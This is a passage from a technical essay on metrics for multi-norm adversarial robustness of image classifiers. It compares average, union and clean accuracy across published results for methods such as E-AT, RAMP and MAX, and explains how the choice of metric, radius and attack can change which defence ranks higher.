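The lost l1 accuracy barely reduces union accuracy. The E-AT network classifies 53.6% of test images correctly under the l1 attack but only 42.4% under all three attacks, so it classifies 11.2% correctly under the l1 attack but not under at least one other. These images raise the average accuracy without raising the union accuracy. For the RAMP network, they make up only 3.7% of the test set.

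### How much of the reversal is noise

The averages in the table span 1.2 points and the unions span 4.5. Croce and Hein report standard deviations between runs of 0.1 points (AVG) to 0.8 (SAT) for the average and 0.6 to 0.8 for the union. The average is therefore not much steadier than the union from run to run, although it differs far less between methods.

SAT is 0.8 points ahead of MAX on the average, but with three runs per method, the standard error of that gap is about 0.5 points, so the lead could easily be chance. MAX is 3.6 points ahead on the union, with a standard error of about 0.6, which leaves little doubt that it is better on that measure.

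The reversal between equal-odds E-AT and RAMP with λ = 5 is firmer. Jiang and Singh give no standard deviation for RAMP's average, but it can't exceed the mean of the three separate standard deviations, which is about 0.4. With five runs of RAMP and three of E-AT, the standard error of the 1.2-point gap in averages is then at most about 0.2 points. For the 2.2-point gap in unions, it is about 0.4. Both gaps look real, although eight runs are not many. Jiang and Singh tested RAMP with the full AutoAttack, while the copied baseline figures come from only its two APGD attacks. The extra attacks can only have lowered RAMP's figures, so they may account for a little of its deficit on the average but not for its lead on the union.

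Better evidence comes from four other comparisons by Croce and Hein, who trained and tested every network themselves. In three, they took a ResNet-18 that was already robust in one norm and trained it for three more epochs with each method, using five random seeds. In the fourth, they trained a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, from scratch. Each cell in the table gives the average first and the union second.

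| Method | Started from l-infinity | Started from l2 | Started from l1 | WideResNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 53.0 / 41.0 | 52.3 / 37.2 | 53.9 / 38.2 | 56.2 / 45.7 |
| AVG | 52.9 / 40.6 | 52.1 / 36.8 | 54.2 / 38.5 | 56.1 / 45.1 |
| MAX | 52.8 / 42.2 | 52.4 / 40.0 | 52.5 / 41.5 | 54.6 / 47.4 |
| MSD | 53.0 / 42.6 | 51.8 / 39.0 | 52.5 / 41.5 | 55.1 / 46.9 |
| E-AT | 53.7 / 42.2 | 53.3 / 39.4 | 54.6 / 40.3 | 56.3 / 46.4 |

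E-AT has the highest average in all four columns but never has the highest union. MAX has a higher union than AVG in every column, by 1.6 to 3.2 points, but which of the two has the higher average varies by column.

The clearest reversal is among the networks that started from l1, where AVG is 1.7 points ahead of MAX on the average but 3.0 points behind on the union, and none of the four standard deviations is above 0.5. MAX is 4.0 points higher than AVG in l-infinity but 1.6 lower in l2 and 7.5 lower in l1. A gain in the weakest norm raises the average only if the other two norms lose less than that in total. Among the networks that started from l2, MAX gains 4.3 points in l-infinity and loses only 3.5 in the other two norms combined, so it is ahead on both the average and the union.

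The average and the union accuracy sometimes rank defenses in the same order. Maini and colleagues print no averages for their CIFAR-10 networks, but the averages calculated from their figures are 48.7% for MAX, 53.8% for AVG and 55.1% for MSD. The union accuracies are 34.9%, 40.6% and 47.0%. MSD is far ahead of AVG in l-infinity and at most a point behind it in l1 and l2. However, its lead over AVG is only 1.3 points on the average, compared with 6.4 on the union.

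### Overlap is invisible to the average

Two networks can have almost the same accuracy in each norm, and so almost the same average, but differ in union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under attacks in all three norms. Union accuracy also depends on how often a network fails on the same images in different norms.

Jiang and Singh applied E-AT and RAMP to the same very large l-infinity-robust network, WideResNet-70-16, and tested both results on all 10,000 test images.

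| Method | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 54.4 | 76.7 | 58.0 | 63.0 | 51.6 |
| RAMP | 54.7 | 74.6 | 57.9 | 62.4 | 53.3 |

Compared with E-AT, RAMP lowers the average by 0.6 points but raises the union by 1.7. Only 0.3 points of that gain come from higher accuracy in l-infinity, the weakest norm. The other 1.4 points come from a drop in the share of test images that survive in l-infinity but fail in another norm, from 2.8% with E-AT to 1.4% with RAMP. On one of the WideResNet-28-10 networks tested, both methods average 62.2%, but the union is 50.5% with E-AT and 52.9% with RAMP.

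One would hope for this result from a method designed to make predictions agree across norms. RAMP would have looked equal or slightly worse on these two networks in a paper that reported only averages.

### How the average came to be reported

Tramèr and Boneh use the average error in their theorem on mutually exclusive perturbations because proving that it must be high also proves that the union error must be high. That makes the average the stronger choice for a negative result like theirs, but not necessarily the right figure for a positive claim about a defence. Their tables report both the average and the union.

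They also drew a conclusion from comparing the two. Because the two figures were close, they inferred that for most images their networks were robust either to every type of perturbation or to none. With only two norms, the gap between the figures measures this exactly, since

$$\text{average} - \text{union} = \tfrac{1}{2}q_1$$

The inference holds for their MAX network on CIFAR-10, where the gap is 3.0 points, so only 6.0% of images are still classified correctly under attack in exactly one norm.

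It holds less well with three norms at the usual, larger radii. For the SAT network in the RAMP comparison, at least 27.6% of test images have mixed results, because that many survive in l2 and fail in another norm. The share could be as high as 41.5% if no image survives in exactly two norms. For RAMP with λ = 5, the range is 21.2% to 26.3%. The average and the union differ only in how they count these images, which are a substantial minority for both networks.

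Maini and colleagues favoured accuracy against the union over averaging. They argued that trade-offs between separate norms are difficult to compare and that union accuracy is the only metric that all the training methods optimise. The second claim is doubtful for AVG because, by their own formula, it minimises a sum of losses.

In *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020) presented SAT as a drastic simplification of training for the average. They conjectured that training has to cover all the perturbation types but need not use them all at once. SAT prepares a network for attacks drawn at random with equal odds, which is in some tension with their concern about safety-critical systems, where an attacker can switch between types of attack.

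Their full method, MNG-AC, adds learned noise to the images and penalises the network when its predictions for different versions of an image disagree. When Croce and Hein retrained it on WideResNet-28-10, its average was 56.0%, within 0.3 points of the best, and its union was 43.3%, the lowest of the multi-norm methods on that network. MAX's average was 1.4 points lower than MNG-AC's, but its union was 4.1 points higher.

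Croce and Hein give no reason for reporting the average except that it was "done in prior works", and note that E-AT has the highest. Their main result, a network with over 51% robustness on CIFAR-10, is a union accuracy, and their tables for the large networks omit the average. Jiang and Singh also cite earlier practice, but to justify making the union their main metric. They object that training for the average case doesn't penalise bad worst-case behaviour. The average seems to have lasted partly out of habit, since by 2022 the researchers who reported it were already basing their main claims on the union.

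### Which attacker the average describes

The average is the right figure when each attack uses one norm, chosen at random with equal odds and independently of the network and the image, and the attacker gets one try. The expected share of images that survive is then the average accuracy. The union would be too pessimistic, because it counts an image as lost if an attack in any of the three norms succeeds. These conditions could describe attacks prepared by many people who know nothing about the defence. Equal odds could also suit a researcher who has no idea which threat will matter and wants to treat the three alike.

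The average gives the three norms equal weight, which affects how SAT and MAX rank. SAT has the higher average because it is better in l2 and l1, while MAX is better in l-infinity. If more than about 43% of attacks are l-infinity and the rest are split equally between the other two norms, MAX has the higher expected accuracy. Neither Tramèr and Boneh nor Croce and Hein claim that real attackers use the norms equally often. An author who knows how often each norm is used should weight the accuracies accordingly. Without that information, a 0.8-point lead in the average is little basis for preferring SAT to MAX.

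The attacker must also be unable to respond to the defence. An attacker who studies the network first and then attacks only in its weakest norm reduces SAT's accuracy to 40.7% and MAX's to 45.7%. Choosing the norm separately for each image reduces these to the union accuracies, 40.4% and 44.0%. The first attacker needs to know only which of the three accuracies is lowest, yet already removes nearly all the partial credit.

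Even a completely random attacker gets close to the union by trying again. An image that survives in two of the three norms survives one random attack with probability 2/3, and k independent ones with probability (2/3)ᵏ. The expected share of survivors after k tries is

$$q_3 + \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k q_2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^k q_1$$

This equals the average when k = 1 and falls towards the union as k grows. The published totals don't determine q₂ and q₁ separately, but they narrow the possible values enough to compare SAT with RAMP at λ = 5. The values are percentages of test images.

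| Random tries per image | SAT | RAMP, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the average) | 54.2 | 53.4 |
| 2 | 45.0 to 48.1 | 47.5 to 48.7 |
| 3 | 41.9 to 45.0 | 45.6 to 46.7 |
| Unlimited (the union) | 40.4 | 44.6 |

SAT is ahead after one try. After two the order is uncertain, and after three RAMP is certainly ahead on these figures. So the average is the right figure for an attacker who picks norms blindly and can't repeat an attack. It is hard to guarantee that an attacker can't repeat an attack on any system that answers more than one query.

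The average also favours a defence that most people would not call robust to several perturbations at once. Besides l-infinity and l1, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against l-infinity changes combined with small rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, rotating or shifting an image leaves black pixels at its edges. They point out that a defence could check for these pixels and send each image to one of two specialist networks, one trained on rotations and shifts and the other on l-infinity attacks. By their figures, this pair would average about 76.8%, compared with 73.0% for a single network trained with AVG. They add that its union accuracy need not be optimal. If the two specialists' failures overlap as little as possible, it could be as low as about 54%, well below the 65.7% of their MAX network.

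### When the union is near zero

The strongest practical argument for the average is that it can show partial progress in weak networks. Union accuracy is close to zero whenever a network fails completely in one norm, however well it does in the others.

An undefended ResNet-18 fails on every image under attack in each of the three norms, so its average and union accuracy are both zero. The l-infinity-trained network with the 38.5% average has a union accuracy of only 7.7%, barely better than zero, but it is a much better starting point for further training. After Croce and Hein trained both networks for three more epochs with E-AT, the l-infinity-trained one reached 41.2% union accuracy and the undefended one 29.8%. The undefended network's clean accuracy also dropped from 94.4% to 66.6%.

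Their MNIST networks show this even more plainly. One trained only in l2 has accuracies of 0.0% in l-infinity, 70.7% in l2 and 59.1% in l1, so its union is 0.0% and its average is 43.3%. After three epochs of E-AT, its union rose to 54.6%, higher than for any of the networks they trained from scratch. The l1 and l2 robustness counted in the average was real, and it became useful as soon as training added robustness in l-infinity.

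The average is only a rough guide to this potential, though. Of the three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 against a single norm, the l1-trained one had the highest average, 49.0%, but the l-infinity-trained one did best after the extra training, despite having the lowest average. Accuracy in l-infinity, the hardest norm at these radii, was a better predictor of which network would do best than the average was.

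The gap between the average and the union can widen as more types of attack are included. With n types, an image that is classified correctly under k of them adds k/n of a point to the average, but it counts toward the union only if k equals n. A network that withstood seven attacks out of eight on every image would score 87.5% on the average and zero on the union. Croce and Hein tested ten networks on eight attacks that none of them had trained on, including patches, fog and image compression. The union accuracies ran from 0.0% to 15.9%, and the averages from 12.2% to 40.4%. Both measures ranked the networks in almost the same order, with only the l-infinity-trained and l2-trained networks changing places. So the average isn't always misleading, and it is a useful second measure where unions are this low.

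### What the union hides

Union accuracy also leaves out information, since it gives the share of images that fail in at least one norm but not which norms they fail in or how many.

Networks with the same union accuracy can differ in their robustness to each norm. When Croce and Hein retrained the l-infinity-robust ResNet-18 with MAX and with E-AT, both versions had a union accuracy of 42.2%. The MAX version was 0.9 points better in l-infinity, and the E-AT version was 1.1 points better in l2 and 2.6 better in l1. E-AT is therefore the clear choice if l1 attacks are a particular worry, but this can't be seen from the union accuracy. The average is higher for E-AT, at 53.7% against 52.8%, so it can serve as a tiebreaker here.

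Their single-norm networks show a larger contrast. The one trained in l2 has a union accuracy of 23.1%, with low accuracy in both l-infinity (29.8%) and l1 (27.5%). The one trained in l1 has a union accuracy of 22.0%, but its accuracy is low only in l-infinity (22.0%) and reaches 60.3% in l1. The first network is slightly better by the union, while the second is 7.0 points better by the average. The average is a fairer measure of how much robustness the second network has, but a poor measure of its accuracy against an attacker who can choose the norm.

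The separate accuracies also show which norm needs improvement. When Jiang and Singh enlarged the l2 radius to 1.5 in one test, an E-AT network had accuracies of 41.0% in l-infinity, 25.5% in l2 and 52.9% in l1. Its average of 39.8% and union accuracy of 25.5% don't show that l2 is the weakest norm. E-AT leaves l2 attacks out of training, which hurts l2 accuracy at this radius. MAX, which includes them, reached 35.7% in l2 and 35.6% on the union.

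A single total failure also reduces union accuracy to zero, however well a network does against other attacks. Jiang and Singh tested a network that other researchers had built to withstand ordinary image damage, such as blur and noise. Against six unfamiliar attacks, it classified about three quarters of images correctly under three of them and 0.0% under adversarial JPEG compression. Its average is 42.7%, but its union accuracy is 0.0%. An l-infinity-trained network in the same test had an average of 46.2% and a union accuracy of 19.1%. Someone whose system never handles JPEG files might reasonably prefer the first network, but would need the results for each attack to see that.

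Union accuracy covers only attackers who use one type of perturbation per image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who combines a smaller l-infinity change with a smaller rotation or shift. Their CIFAR-10 network for those two threats had a union accuracy of 65.7%, but only 56.0% accuracy under the combined attack. The drop was much smaller for the mixtures of l1 and l-infinity changes described earlier, so for the usual three norms, union accuracy is probably a fair estimate of accuracy under such mixtures. For a broader set of threats, it can be too high, and the average even more so.

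## Clean accuracy in multi-norm tables

The average over norms and the union both exclude accuracy on unperturbed images, although most images a deployed classifier receives may well be unperturbed. Adversarial training usually lowers this clean accuracy, so a reader comparing two defences often has to weigh a loss on clean images against a gain under attack. The way a table presents clean accuracy can change which defence looks better.

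### The size of the loss

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with undefended ones. For 41 of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in the l-infinity ranking, it had the clean accuracy of an undefended model with exactly the same architecture. The robust models' clean accuracy was 7.9 points lower on average, with losses from 2.2 to 15.8 points. In l2, at the usual radius of 0.5, the average loss over nine such pairs was 4.0 points, which fits the weaker attack.

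VanillaBench has no multi-norm ranking, but the loss of clean accuracy seems to be larger with multi-norm training. The undefended ResNet-18 that Croce and Hein used has 94.4% clean accuracy. Their five multi-norm methods reach 80.4% to 84.6% on the same architecture, a loss of 10 to 14 points.

### Why robustness costs clean accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that some of the loss in clean accuracy may be unavoidable, because the most accurate classifier relies on features that an attacker can easily change. In their artificial task, one strong feature is right 95% of the time and many weak features together are right more than 99% of the time, but a small l-infinity perturbation can reverse only the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh later used nearly the same task to show a trade-off between l-infinity and l1 robustness.

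The trade-off comes from inputs on which the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. Without an attack, such an input arises when the strong feature is wrong, which happens for 5% of images, and the right answer is −1. Under attack, it arises when the strong feature is right, which happens for 95% of images, and the right answer is +1. The two cases look identical, so the classifier has to answer them the same way. Each point of clean error can therefore buy at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy. With p for the reliability of the strong feature, the theorem reads

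$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1 - \text{clean accuracy})$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. More training data would not help here, because the limit holds even when the distribution is known exactly.

On real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on the MNIST digits, probably because the attacked images served as extra examples. With the full training sets, it lowered clean accuracy, and stronger attacks lowered it further.

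Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts, the error on clean images and what they call the boundary error. The second part is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to cross it. In terms of accuracy,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} - \text{boundary error}$$

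Training can raise robust accuracy by moving the decision boundary away from the images, even if this puts some of them on the wrong side. "Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" gives a toy example in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the true label alternates between neighbouring intervals of width ε. A perfect classifier has 100% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, because every input is within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy. The example is weak evidence about photographs, because its attacker can change an input's true label, which the CIFAR-10 radii are meant to prevent. But for any classifier, robust error is the sum of clean error and the share of inputs that are classified correctly until they are attacked, and the same split applies to union accuracy.

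Jiang and Singh offer a more practical explanation. Attacked images follow a different distribution from clean ones, so training on them makes a network less suited to clean images. They expect clean accuracy to fall further for methods such as MAX, which always train on the worst attack. Consistent with this, MAX has a lower clean accuracy (80.4%) than AVG (84.6%).

### Whether more data and larger networks close the gap

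The gap in clean accuracy between robust and undefended models has shrunk over time. According to Bunzel, the l-infinity models published in 2020 average 84.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and those published in 2024 average 91.4%, while the best undefended model stayed at 99.5%. The ten most robust models average 93.7%. In l2, the most robust model has 95.5% clean accuracy, 0.2 points above its undefended reference. Bunzel had no figure for the exact architecture and used a smaller network as the reference, so the real loss is probably larger than this comparison suggests.

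Extra training data may matter more than model size. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) lists published l-infinity results with and without a million extra generated training images. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with the extra images has 88.6% clean and 61.0% robust accuracy, compared with 85.3% and 57.2% for a much larger WideResNet-70-16 trained without them. The training methods also differ, and another WideResNet-28-10 trained with the same number of generated images has only 86.0% clean accuracy, at nearly the same robust accuracy (60.7%).

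Jiang and Singh used RAMP to retrain l-infinity-robust networks of several sizes. A ResNet-18 reached 81.5% clean and 42.9% union accuracy, and a WideResNet-28-10 previously trained on extra data reached 89.4% and 52.9%. A WideResNet-70-16, also trained on extra data, exceeded the WideResNet-28-10 by only 1.2 points in clean accuracy and 0.4 points in union accuracy.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also reports diminishing returns to size. In its fitted curve, each tenfold increase in the number of parameters lowers the success rate of attacks by 13.4 points. The attacks were random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, so the curve provides little evidence about lp robustness and none about the loss of clean accuracy.

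More data and larger networks have therefore reduced the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but have not removed it. Nobody knows whether the rest would disappear with still more data or whether, as in the artificial task, part of it is permanent.

### An image that fails clean fails in every column

A network with 74.4% clean accuracy misclassifies 25.6% of the test images without any attack, and those images also count as errors in all three norms. The clean column and the three robust columns are therefore not independent. Correcting a clean error raises clean accuracy, and also raises robust accuracy in each norm where the image withstands the attack.

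Averaging clean accuracy with the three robust accuracies extends the partial credit that the three-norm average already gives. An image that the network classifies correctly when unperturbed earns a full point if it withstands the attacks in all three norms, three quarters of a point if it withstands them in two, half a point if it withstands them in one, and a quarter of a point even if the attacks succeed in all three.

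### Separate column, sum or fourth term

Most multi-norm papers print clean accuracy in a separate column. Croce and Hein put it first, followed by the three robust accuracies, their average, and the union. Jiang and Singh do the same but omit the average. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) also reports "natural" accuracy separately, although its "Union" column is the mean of the l-infinity and l2 accuracies. Bunzel argues for keeping clean accuracy separate because the trade-off has two dimensions and any weighted average of them hides information.

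Another habit is to add clean and robust accuracy together. Jin and colleagues write that recent work measures the trade-off this way, and they print the sum for l-infinity networks:

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Sum | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.1 | 46.3 | 132.3 | 59.8 | 23.9 | 83.8 |
| Suzuki and colleagues | 90.2 | 50.2 | 140.4 | 73.1 | 24.3 | 97.4 |
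| Waseda and colleagues | 90.9 | 50.8 | 141.7 | 72.5 | 24.2 | 96.7 |
| Waseda and colleagues, with S2O | 90.5 | 53.2 | 143.6 | 72.4 | 27.1 | 99.5 |

The columns for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, show the weakness of the sum. The sum for the method by Suzuki and colleagues is 13.6 points higher than for standard adversarial training, but 13.2 of those points come from clean accuracy. Bunzel reports 80.75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 for an undefended WideResNet-28-10. If that network's robust accuracy is zero, its sum is only three points below that of the adversarially trained network in the first row, which has a slightly different architecture.

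Clean accuracy can also be included in the average as a fourth term. The multi-norm papers compared here don't report such an average, but a reader who averages a whole row of their tables will calculate one.

### Results with a larger l2 radius

A test by Jiang and Singh shows how much this fourth term can affect the average. They raised the l2 radius from 0.5 to 1.5, with the other radii at 12 for l1 and 8/255 for l-infinity. They trained one set of ResNet-18 networks from scratch and made another by retraining an l-infinity-robust network. The two averages in the table are calculated from their figures.

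| Method | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union | Average of three norms | Average with clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From scratch** | | | | | | | |
| E-AT | 83.5 | 41.0 | 25.5 | 52.9 | 25.5 | 39.8 | 50.7 |
| MAX | 74.6 | 42.9 | 35.7 | 50.3 | 35.6 | 43.0 | 50.9 |
| RAMP | 74.4 | 43.4 | 37.2 | 51.1 | 37.1 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
| **Retrained** | | | | | | | |
| E-AT | 80.2 | 42.8 | 31.5 | 52.4 | 31.5 | 42.2 | 51.7 |
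| MAX | 74.8 | 43.8 | 36.7 | 50.2 | 36.6 | 43.6 | 51.4 |
| RAMP | 74.9 | 43.7 | 37.0 | 50.2 | 36.9 | 43.6 | 51.5 |

Among the networks trained from scratch, RAMP is 11.6 points ahead of E-AT on the union and 4.1 points ahead on the three-norm average. Including clean accuracy as a fourth term in the average reduces RAMP's lead to 0.8 points, because E-AT's 9.1-point advantage on clean images offsets most of its deficit in l2.

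Adding clean accuracy to the average as a fourth term changes the order of the retrained networks. E-AT has the lowest union accuracy and the lowest three-norm average, but the highest four-term average. It leads the next network by only 0.3 points on that average, while its union accuracy is 5.4 points lower.

Boundary error explains the large gap in union accuracy between the networks trained from scratch. For E-AT, 58.0% of test images are classified correctly when clean but misclassified under attack in at least one norm, compared with 37.3% for RAMP. RAMP's clean accuracy is 9.1 points lower than E-AT's, but its boundary error is 20.7 points lower, so its union accuracy is 11.6 points higher.

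### What share of images would have to be attacked

An average of clean and robust accuracy contains a hidden assumption about how often attacks happen. Suppose that someone attacks a share s of the images, always in whichever norm works, and leaves the rest alone. The expected accuracy is

$$(1-s)\times\text{clean accuracy} + s\times\text{union accuracy}$$

When both networks are trained from scratch, E-AT is 9.1 points more accurate than RAMP on unattacked images and 11.6 points less accurate on attacked ones. If a share s of the images is attacked, their expected accuracies are equal when 9.1(1 − s) = 11.6s, which gives s = 9.1/20.7, or about 44%. E-AT has the higher expected accuracy below that share, and RAMP has the higher above it.

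The table also includes the undefended ResNet-18, which misclassifies every image under attack at the usual radii and therefore at any larger radius.

| Share of images attacked | Undefended | E-AT | MAX | RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.4 | 83.5 | 74.6 | 74.4 |
| 10% | 85.0 | 77.7 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| 30% | 66.1 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 63.2 |
| 50% | 47.2 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 55.8 |
| 75% | 23.6 | 40.0 | 45.4 | 46.4 |
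| 100% | 0.0 | 25.5 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

E-AT is the best choice only when between about 30% and 44% of images are attacked. When fewer are attacked, having no defence is better on this measure. MAX is never the best of the four. It beats RAMP only when fewer than about 12% of images are attacked, and in that range E-AT and the undefended network both beat MAX.

Ranking by the sum of clean and union accuracy assumes that half of all images are attacked, because the sum is twice the expected accuracy at s = 50%. The four-column average gives clean images a quarter of the weight, so it equals the expected accuracy when three quarters of images are attacked in a norm chosen at random. If the same share were attacked in the most effective norm, RAMP would lead E-AT by 6.4 points instead of 0.8.

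The 44% threshold is approximate. At the usual radii, E-AT's clean accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs. Raising or lowering its clean accuracy by that much here would put the threshold between 39% and 48%. For the retrained networks, the threshold is close to 50%.

The formula also gives all mistakes equal weight. An attacker presumably chooses images on which a mistake does harm, so errors under attack may be more harmful than ordinary ones. If each did ten times as much harm, RAMP would be a better choice than E-AT once 7% of images were attacked. Someone who deploys a classifier may have a rough idea of both the share of images attacked and the harm per error, but whoever compiles a benchmark table can't know either, which is a good reason to report the two accuracies separately.

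### One setting per method is a weak comparison

Many training methods have a setting that moves the network along the trade-off. The best known is the weight in TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues built from their split of the robust error. TRADES minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)\right]$$

The first term is the loss on the clean image, where f(x) is the network's prediction. The second term penalises the network if an allowed perturbation changes that prediction. A smaller λ makes this penalty heavier. In the toy example with alternating labels, as λ approaches zero, training tends towards the classifier that always gives the same answer, and as λ grows, it tends towards the one that is perfect on clean images. Other papers write the weight as β = 1/λ, so a larger β means more emphasis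 on robustness.

The same method can have quite different results in two papers. For TRADES on ResNet-18, *Generalist++* reports 87.9% clean and 40.3% l-infinity accuracy with β = 1, while *S2O* reports 82.9% and 48.6%. *S2O* probably used a larger β, although the training recipes may also differ in other ways. The differences of 5.0 points in clean accuracy and 8.3 in robust accuracy are larger than many differences between methods.

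Wang and colleagues also give results for ordinary adversarial training with two weights on the attacked images. With all the weight on attacked images, their ResNet-18 has 84.3% clean and 44.4% l-infinity accuracy. Moving half the weight to clean images raises clean accuracy to 87.3% and lowers l-infinity accuracy to 40.1%. On the larger WRN-32-10, the same change raises clean accuracy by 2.0 points and lowers robustness by only 1.3 points. The trade-off thus depends on the architecture, so a weight that suits one network may not suit another.

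In RAMP, λ multiplies the term that makes predictions under different attacks agree, so increasing it has the opposite effect from increasing λ in TRADES. Jiang and Singh tried six values from 1.5 to 6 when training from scratch and found that clean accuracy fell as λ rose. At the usual radii, λ = 2 gives 82.1% clean and 44.0% union accuracy, and λ = 5 gives 81.2% and 44.6%. Expected accuracy is therefore higher with λ = 2 if fewer than 60% of images are attacked.

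E-AT never trains on l2 attacks, so raising the l2 radius doesn't make its training harder. Its clean accuracy was 83.5% at the larger radius, close to its usual 82.2%. RAMP's clean accuracy fell from 82.1% to 74.4% and MAX's from 80.4% to 74.6%, because both had to defend against larger perturbations. A version of E-AT that sometimes trained on l2 might well be closer to MAX in both clean and robust accuracy. The comparison shows that E-AT as published is a poor defence at this radius, but not that its way of sampling norms is worse at every level of clean accuracy.

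### Curves and ratios

Training each method at several settings and plotting clean accuracy against union accuracy gives a fairer comparison. If one method's curve lies above another's throughout, that method has higher union accuracy at every level of clean accuracy, and is better whatever share of images is attacked. If the curves cross, the better method depends on that share.

The published multi-norm results at the usual radii include one point for most methods and two for RAMP. The last two columns are calculated from Jiang and Singh's figures.

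| Method | Clean | Union | Clean plus union | Union divided by clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 84.6 | 40.1 | 124.7 | 47.4% |
| SAT | 83.9 | 40.4 | 124.3 | 48.2% |
| E-AT, equal odds | 82.2 | 42.4 | 124.6 | 51.6% |
| RAMP, λ = 2 | 82.1 | 44.0 | 126.1 | 53.6% |
| RAMP, λ = 5 | 81.2 | 44.6 | 125.8 | 54.9% |
| MSD | 81.1 | 43.9 | 125.0 | 54.1% |
| MAX | 80.4 | 44.0 | 124.4 | 54.7% |

The sum of clean and union accuracy is almost the same for AVG, SAT, E-AT and MAX, between 124.3 and 124.7. These methods seem to trade clean accuracy for union accuracy at about one for one, so they differ mostly in how they balance the two. RAMP has a slightly higher sum at both settings. It has more clean accuracy than MAX and at least as much union accuracy, so on these figures it is preferable to MAX whatever share of images is attacked. The lead is small compared with the variation between runs, which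 for MAX is 0.5 points in clean accuracy and 0.7 in union accuracy.

When Jin and colleagues added S2O, a penalty on correlations between the network's weights, to RAMP at the larger l2 radius, clean accuracy rose from 74.4% to 74.9% and union accuracy from 37.1% to 37.5%. Because both rose, RAMP with S2O scores higher under any weighting of the two, and the comparison doesn't need a trade-off curve. However, gains of about half a point could easily be chance.

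Curves can also mislead. They require several training runs per method, so authors may explore their own method thoroughly but copy a single point for each rival, as happened with RAMP. If authors use the test images to choose the best setting, that point will look slightly too good. A curve for l-infinity accuracy alone also can't show how union accuracy changes.

Dividing union accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of correctly classified images that remain correctly classified under every attack. This separates a network's robustness from its accuracy on clean images. At the larger l2 radius, the share is 30.5% for E-AT and 49.9% for RAMP.

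Ranking networks by the ratio of union accuracy to clean accuracy, however, rewards them for misclassifying difficult images. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" has 10% clean accuracy and 10% union accuracy, so its ratio is perfect. The published results contain a milder case. MAX and RAMP with λ = 2 both have 44.0% union accuracy, and RAMP's clean accuracy is 1.7 percentage points higher. Yet MAX has the higher ratio, 54.7% compared with 53.6%, because an attacker can break RAMP's additional correct answers.

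## Comparing averages between papers

Most of the comparisons above are within one table, where every network was tested with similar attacks at the same radii. Averages from two papers are harder to compare, because the papers may differ in norms, radii, attacks, number of test images, architecture, training data, and whether competing methods were retrained or their published results copied. Many of these differences can shift an average by more than the 1.2 points between the highest and lowest averages in the RAMP comparison.

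### Norms and radii

The choice of norms can change which of two networks has the higher average. This table uses the accuracies that Jiang and Singh list for two networks trained from scratch at the usual radii.

| Norms in the average | E-AT, equal odds | RAMP, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity and l2 | 55.1 | 55.9 |
| l-infinity and l1 | 48.2 | 47.2 |
| All three | 54.6 | 53.4 |

RAMP leads when the average leaves out l1 but trails when l1 is included. A paper that tests only l-infinity and l2 could therefore rank these methods differently from one that tests all three norms, even with the same networks and attacks.

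Radii have a much larger effect. Jiang and Singh trained RAMP from scratch on the same architecture for several sets of radii. Its average over the three norms is 53.5% at the usual radii, 65.8% with the l-infinity radius cut to 2/255, and 43.9% with the l2 radius raised to 1.5.

Papers can use the same column heading, such as "l2", for accuracies measured at different radii. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues report 57.3% l2 accuracy at a radius of 64/255 (about 0.25) for a ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training, while Jiang and Singh report 38.3% at a radius of 2 for a ResNet-50 retrained with RAMP. These are very different tests. Tiny differences in radius are harmless, such as when some CIFAR-10 papers use an l2 radius of 0.5 and others use 128/255, which is 0.502.

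### Attacks and test images

*Generalist++*, by Wang and colleagues, reports accuracies under both 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, so a reader can see how changing only the attack affects an average. Its averages cover l-infinity and l2. The methods they retrained include SCORE, which uses a different definition of robust error, and FAT, which trains on weaker attacks.

| Method (ResNet-18) | Average under PGD | Average under AutoAttack |
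|---|---|---|
| SCORE | 53.0 | 44.2 |
| FAT | 52.7 | 49.5 |

SCORE is slightly ahead of FAT under PGD but more than five points behind under AutoAttack. Comparing SCORE's PGD figure from one paper with FAT's AutoAttack figure from another would give SCORE a misleading lead of 3.5 points.

The same problem can affect a claim that a new method helps at all. Jin and colleagues tested their S2O penalty at several strengths on an l-infinity-trained ResNet-18. At a strength of 0.3, which they used in most experiments, the penalty raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.8% to 54.2% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.1% to 46.5%. At 0.1, it raised both accuracies.

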